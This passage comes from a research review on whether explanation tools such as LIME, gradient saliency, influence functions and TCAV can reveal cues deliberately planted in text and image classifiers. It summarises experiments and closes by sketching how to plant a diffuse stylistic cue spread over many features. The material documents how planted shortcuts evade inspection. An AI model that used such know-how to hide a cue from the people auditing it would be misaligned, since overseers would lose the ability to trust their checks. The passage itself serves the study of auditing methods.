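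It matters to confirm that the classifier uses the planted word, because if it doesn't, a tool that leaves the word out of its explanation is not wrong. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained some text classifiers on data with a cue and others of the same types on the original data. They tested both on texts in which only the cue predicted the label. The classifiers trained with the cue got at least 99.7 per cent of these texts right, while the others got 50 per cent, which is chance. The classifiers trained with the cue must therefore have used it, so a faithful explanation of their predictions should rank the planted words highest.

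Without a planted cue, researchers often judge an explanation by how well it agrees with people's reasons for the same label. That standard is unsuitable for latent attributes. For example, a classifier may call an article false because of the publisher's spelling, which nobody would give as a reason.

### How attribution tools work

An attribution tool takes one prediction and estimates what contributed to it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the classifier's outputs. To explain the score of a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies that resemble the original count more. A copy at distance D gets the weight

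exp(−D² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The linear model may use only K words, typically six or ten in the paper's experiments, so that a person can take in the result.

In the message "you people are trash again today", deleting "trash" would lower the probability of hate speech from about 0.35 to 0.11 if the sentiment score stayed the same. LIME would therefore give that word a large positive weight.

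Because LIME lists only K words, it can miss most of an attribute that is spread across many features. In an earlier example, 190 features each added 0.02 to a document's log-odds and one conspicuous word added 1.5. Even if LIME measured every contribution perfectly, a list of ten features would cover only 1.68 of the 5.3 total, or about a third. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with images, which LIME explains by hiding patches. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding patches cannot explain why, because the colour is everywhere in the image.

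Gradient saliency instead uses the classifier's internal formula to calculate gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Neural text classifiers represent each word as a list of numbers, so each word has a list of gradients that the tool must reduce to one score. It can average the gradients, take the square root of the sum of their squares, or multiply each gradient by its input and add up the products, which is called gradient × input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between a neutral input, such as a row of blanks, and the real text. This helps because a very confident classifier may hardly respond to small changes.

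For a weighted sum, these methods give little information beyond the weights themselves. The gradient for feature j is its weight wⱼ, and gradient × input is wⱼxⱼ, the feature's contribution. Integrated gradients also gives wⱼxⱼ if the neutral input is all zeros. The results therefore have the same faults as the weights, including those caused by suppressor variables. The output of boosted trees changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a tester needs a method such as LIME instead.

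Instance attribution explains a prediction with training examples instead of words. Influence functions estimate how much the prediction would change if a given training example counted more or less, because retraining the classifier for every example would take too long. Ranking the training examples by their similarity to the classified text takes less computation. Both methods give the tester a list of whole training texts, and the tester has to work out what they have in common.

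### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The simplest was a made-up word that determined the label. In the second kind, the made-up word determined the label only if another special word was present. The third used two made-up words whose order determined the label. A classifier that only counts single words could not learn the third cue, since both orders give the same counts. The researchers tested two kinds of neural network that can take word order into account, BERT and the older LSTM, which processes a text word by word.

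The modified datasets were 20 per cent larger than the originals. On ordinary test data, the classifiers trained with a cue lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

Each attribution method then ranked the words in a text by importance. For a one-word cue, the method's precision was the share of texts in which it ranked that word first. For a two-word cue, it was the average share of the top two places that the cue words filled. The table gives results for the short film reviews.

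| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

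The best method for one network could be among the worst for the other. Gradient × input always found the single word in the LSTM but usually missed it in BERT. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of each two-word cue in the LSTM. A method that worked on a simple cue could also do much worse on a slightly harder one. On long reviews, the precision of gradient × input for the LSTM fell from 1.00 for a single word to 0.35 for a word in context.

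Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging BERT's gradients instead of taking their length lowered precision on the single word from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients, precision on the same task ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, depending partly on the choice of neutral input. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't measure precision to choose these settings. Bastings and colleagues report only one training run for each classifier, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

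These cues were easier to find than most real ones. They predicted the label perfectly, whereas a dialect or house style may be only moderately associated with it. The researchers also knew how many words to look for, and every text they explained contained the cue. Tools that miss these cues are unlikely to do better on weaker ones, which even tools that pass these tests may miss.

### Highlighting words inside training examples

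Word highlights and influential examples each leave some of the work to the tester. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) combines them in a method called training-feature attribution. The method finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then highlights the words responsible for their influence. One version calculates the gradient of the influence with respect to each word in the training example. The tester can read the highlighted examples or count how often words recur across them.

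Another version inspects a neural classifier by training a logistic regression on word counts to distinguish the most influential training examples from the least influential. The words with the largest weights are possible cues.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tested the methods on a cue that other researchers had found. Some film reviews contain a numerical rating such as "7/10", and a classifier can rely on it and ignore the rest of the review. When they replaced the ratings in 100 test reviews with the opposite extreme, BERT's prediction changed for 38 per cent of them. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among a method's top five words.

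| Method | Reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Gradient | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Influence of training examples | 0% |
| Influence + gradient | 98% |
| Influence + integrated gradients | 78% |
| Influence + logistic regression | 48% |
| Similarity + gradient | 84% |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similarity + logistic regression | 99% |

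The best combinations were almost perfect, but two of the six did worse than the plain gradient. Every test review contained a rating, which made the cue easier to find. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say that the main limitation of their approach is that it depends on a suitable set of validation texts. In the same research, the methods found a single planted word in only 12 to 13 per cent of cases. Bastings and colleagues say this was probably because the gradients were averaged.

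The method can also find cues that do not depend on particular words. In textual inference, a classifier may predict entailment whenever the two sentences share many words. Highlighting words in the test sentences does not reveal this rule, because every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Training examples contain both shared and unshared words, so highlighting only the shared ones does reveal it. The combined methods ranked a shared word as most important in 38 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for a random choice.

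Pezeshkpour and colleagues also applied the tools to the Davidson tweets, which Sap and colleagues had shown to produce classifiers biased against African-American English. They trained BERT on 5,000 of the tweets and examined its mistakes. Reading the influential training tweets revealed nothing obvious. Apart from known hate terms, the combined method returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "white" changed 33 per cent of predictions on tweets that contained it. The figure was 14 per cent for "you" and 8 per cent for "!", compared with 2 per cent for a random word.

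The classifier evidently responds to these words, but a tester who had never heard of the dialect problem would have no reason to suspect it from an exclamation mark and "you". Some of the words may also be legitimate evidence, since "white trash" is an insult.

The researchers then tested whether people could use the tools. They planted cues in film reviews and recruited nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. For one cue, they inserted six neutral adjectives into positive reviews. For another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with six common first names. For the third, they kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. Each student did three tasks, each with a different tool and cue, and saw ten reviews that the classifier had got wrong. The students could also type in their own texts to test a guess.

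| Tool | Planted cues identified | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influence + gradient | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who received only training examples gave up early. Students found the most cues with the combined tool but still missed more than half, even though they knew that a cue existed and that it consisted of particular words. With nine students, the difference between 32 and 47 per cent may be due to chance, but the difference between either figure and 4 per cent is less likely to be.

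### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a cue

A tester who suspects a cue can choose inputs that contain it and check whether the tool highlights it, but without that suspicion the tester may never examine such an input, or may not recognise the highlight as a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared the two situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

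The researchers planted one of three cues (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this moved more than 85 per cent of those images into the cue's class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10 per cent.

Next they compared the networks' explanations using a measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For a known cue, they compared the faulty network's explanation with the correct one, which highlights only the cue. For an unknown cue, they used images without it and compared the faulty network's explanations with the sound network's. If the two are similar, a tester can't tell from the explanations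 that the network is faulty.

On hand X-rays with the tag, the four gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when compared with the right answer, so a tester who suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. None of the methods reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The methods also raised false alarms. On dog photographs with the tag, the plain gradient was compared with the explanation expected of a network that relies on the tag, and it scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. It highlighted the tag at least as clearly in the network that did not use it, so a tester who suspected the tag would have found apparent confirmation in both networks.

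The evidence on unknown cues is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the images had no tag, the similarity between the two networks' explanations was 0.64 to 0.75 with one gradient method but 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three, which is mostly weak by the researchers' rule. The explanations did differ, but a tester normally has only one network and cannot tell how a sound network's explanations would look.

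Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible faulty cues. The explanation tools included TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the tester defines. The table gives the median ratings.

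| Explanation | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient highlights | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues clearly rejected the faulty classifier. TCAV requires the tester to name the concept, so these participants confirmed a possible cue rather than discovering one. Among participants who had not been told about the cues, gradient highlights and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier to 3, which suggests some unease but not rejection. The medians are rather erratic, since participants who knew about the possible cues but saw no explanation rated the faulty classifier above the sound one.

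*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanation tools when the cue is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some of these tools may be effective.

### What people notice in a faulty model

In an earlier and more encouraging experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad husky and wolf classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. These included a husky in snow that the classifier labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labeled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's highlights.

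| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights probably helped, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without them. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after being asked how the classifier worked. Twelve had already suspected it after seeing the ten predictions without any explanation.

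In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on single words to tell messages in a Christian newsgroup from those in an atheist one. It was 94 per cent accurate on held-out messages but only 57 per cent on websites about the same subjects. One reason was the word "Posting" in the message headers. It occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheist group. Crowdworkers read LIME's explanations and marked words to delete. Classifiers retrained without those words did better on the websites, although the workers had no expertise in machine learning and did not know about the websites.

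The workers found the words without being told which ones to suspect. But a reader can easily see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The words that make up a latent attribute often look harmless or even relevant, so the same workers might have left them in.

People can also miss a fault in a model they can read in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw its weights and others only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, and its predictions were the same for everyone in nearly every case.

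The model's weights added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, participants who saw the weights corrected the price less than those who did not, although seeing the weights should have helped them notice the error. The difference, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.3 in the second and 0.4 in the fourth.

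The third experiment found no difference between the groups, perhaps because participants had estimated each price before they saw the model, which may have made them look more closely at the apartment. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms removed any significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the weights gave people too much to read and distracted them from the apartment. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

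These participants were members of the public, not specialists looking for faults, and they priced one apartment at a time. The researchers used the weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice, so reading weights can help someone who is looking for a fault, at least in a model with two or eight features.

Professionals have trouble too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data and one of two tools. Six used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and five used SHAP on boosted trees. The researchers had altered the data to create common faults, and they asked participants a question about each affected feature.

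| Fault | How the researchers introduced it | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Set age to 38 for 10 per cent of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped working hours into four ranges | 3 of 11 |

The data scientists did better on two tasks that did not depend on altered data. Ten saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight suggested improvements based on a set of misclassified cases.

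The redundant features most resemble a latent attribute, because the two columns split the importance of education between them. Eight of the 11 participants missed this even though the researchers had asked them about both columns. A house style may spread its influence across hundreds of features, and no one would ask the inspector about those features.

Eleven people are too few to estimate rates precisely, but Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many were inclined to deploy a model despite noticing something suspicious, even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced participants did this less often.

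A later experiment suggests that such tools can make people less careful. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those given explanatory charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as a control group without them, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers think people stop once they have a plausible answer, which they can get quickly from a chart. The experiment measured general understanding, not detection of a planted fault, but an inspector who stops at the first plausible answer is unlikely to find a fault that can be seen only by looking at hundreds of features.

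### Cues spread over many features

Most of these experiments planted a word, a pair of words or a visible patch, which differs from a latent attribute built from hundreds of weak features. Bastings and colleagues chose word-level cues partly because highlights are well suited to showing such cues, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

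In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues planted the cue that comes closest to a diffuse one. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. Each feature occurred in 10 per cent of the training reviews in one class and 20 per cent in the other, but equally often in both classes in the test data. In the training data, one such feature predicts the class correctly 55 per cent of the time, and ten independent ones together do so about 68 per cent of the time.

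Ribeiro and colleagues then made pairs of classifiers whose accuracy was almost equal on the validation data but differed by at least 5 points on the test data. A simulated user chose between them by counting the predictions that, according to the explanations, depended on the artificial features. LIME's explanations led to better choices than those from a method that deleted the most influential words one by one. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature, so the test could not show whether a person would realise that ten ordinary-looking words belonged together.

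Some of the other cues were slightly spread out. The blurred background covered much of the image, and the gradient methods and TCAV had trouble with it even when the researchers knew it was there. The planted adjectives and names came in sets of six, but the published averages combine them with the pronouns, so readers can't tell from those averages which cue was hardest.

Some newer tests, such as the search for reward-model biases described earlier, use language models to look for planted cues, but Wang and colleagues planted only simple attributes in that test.

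An experimenter could plant a house style using the same logic that Bastings and colleagues used for single words. Suppose there are 400 pairs of interchangeable expressions, such as "while" and "whilst". The experimenter invents two publishers and assigns 80 per cent of the positive examples to the first and 80 per cent of the negative examples to the second, with the remaining articles in each class going to the other publisher. Wherever either expression in a pair would fit, the first publisher uses one of them 55 per cent of the time and the second uses it 45 per cent of the time.

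A single style choice identifies the publisher only 55 per cent of the time. Combining 100 such independent choices in an article would identify it about 84 per cent of the time, enough to predict the label with about 70 per cent accuracy. To confirm that a classifier had learned the style, the experimenter could rewrite the same articles in the other publisher's style and measure how much their scores change.

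Scoring the tools would be harder. A list of ten correct words would cover at most ten of the 400 pairs, and an inspector might still not realise what the words had in common. So the test would have to measure whether the inspector could identify the style as a whole, for example by having the inspector sort new articles by publisher.
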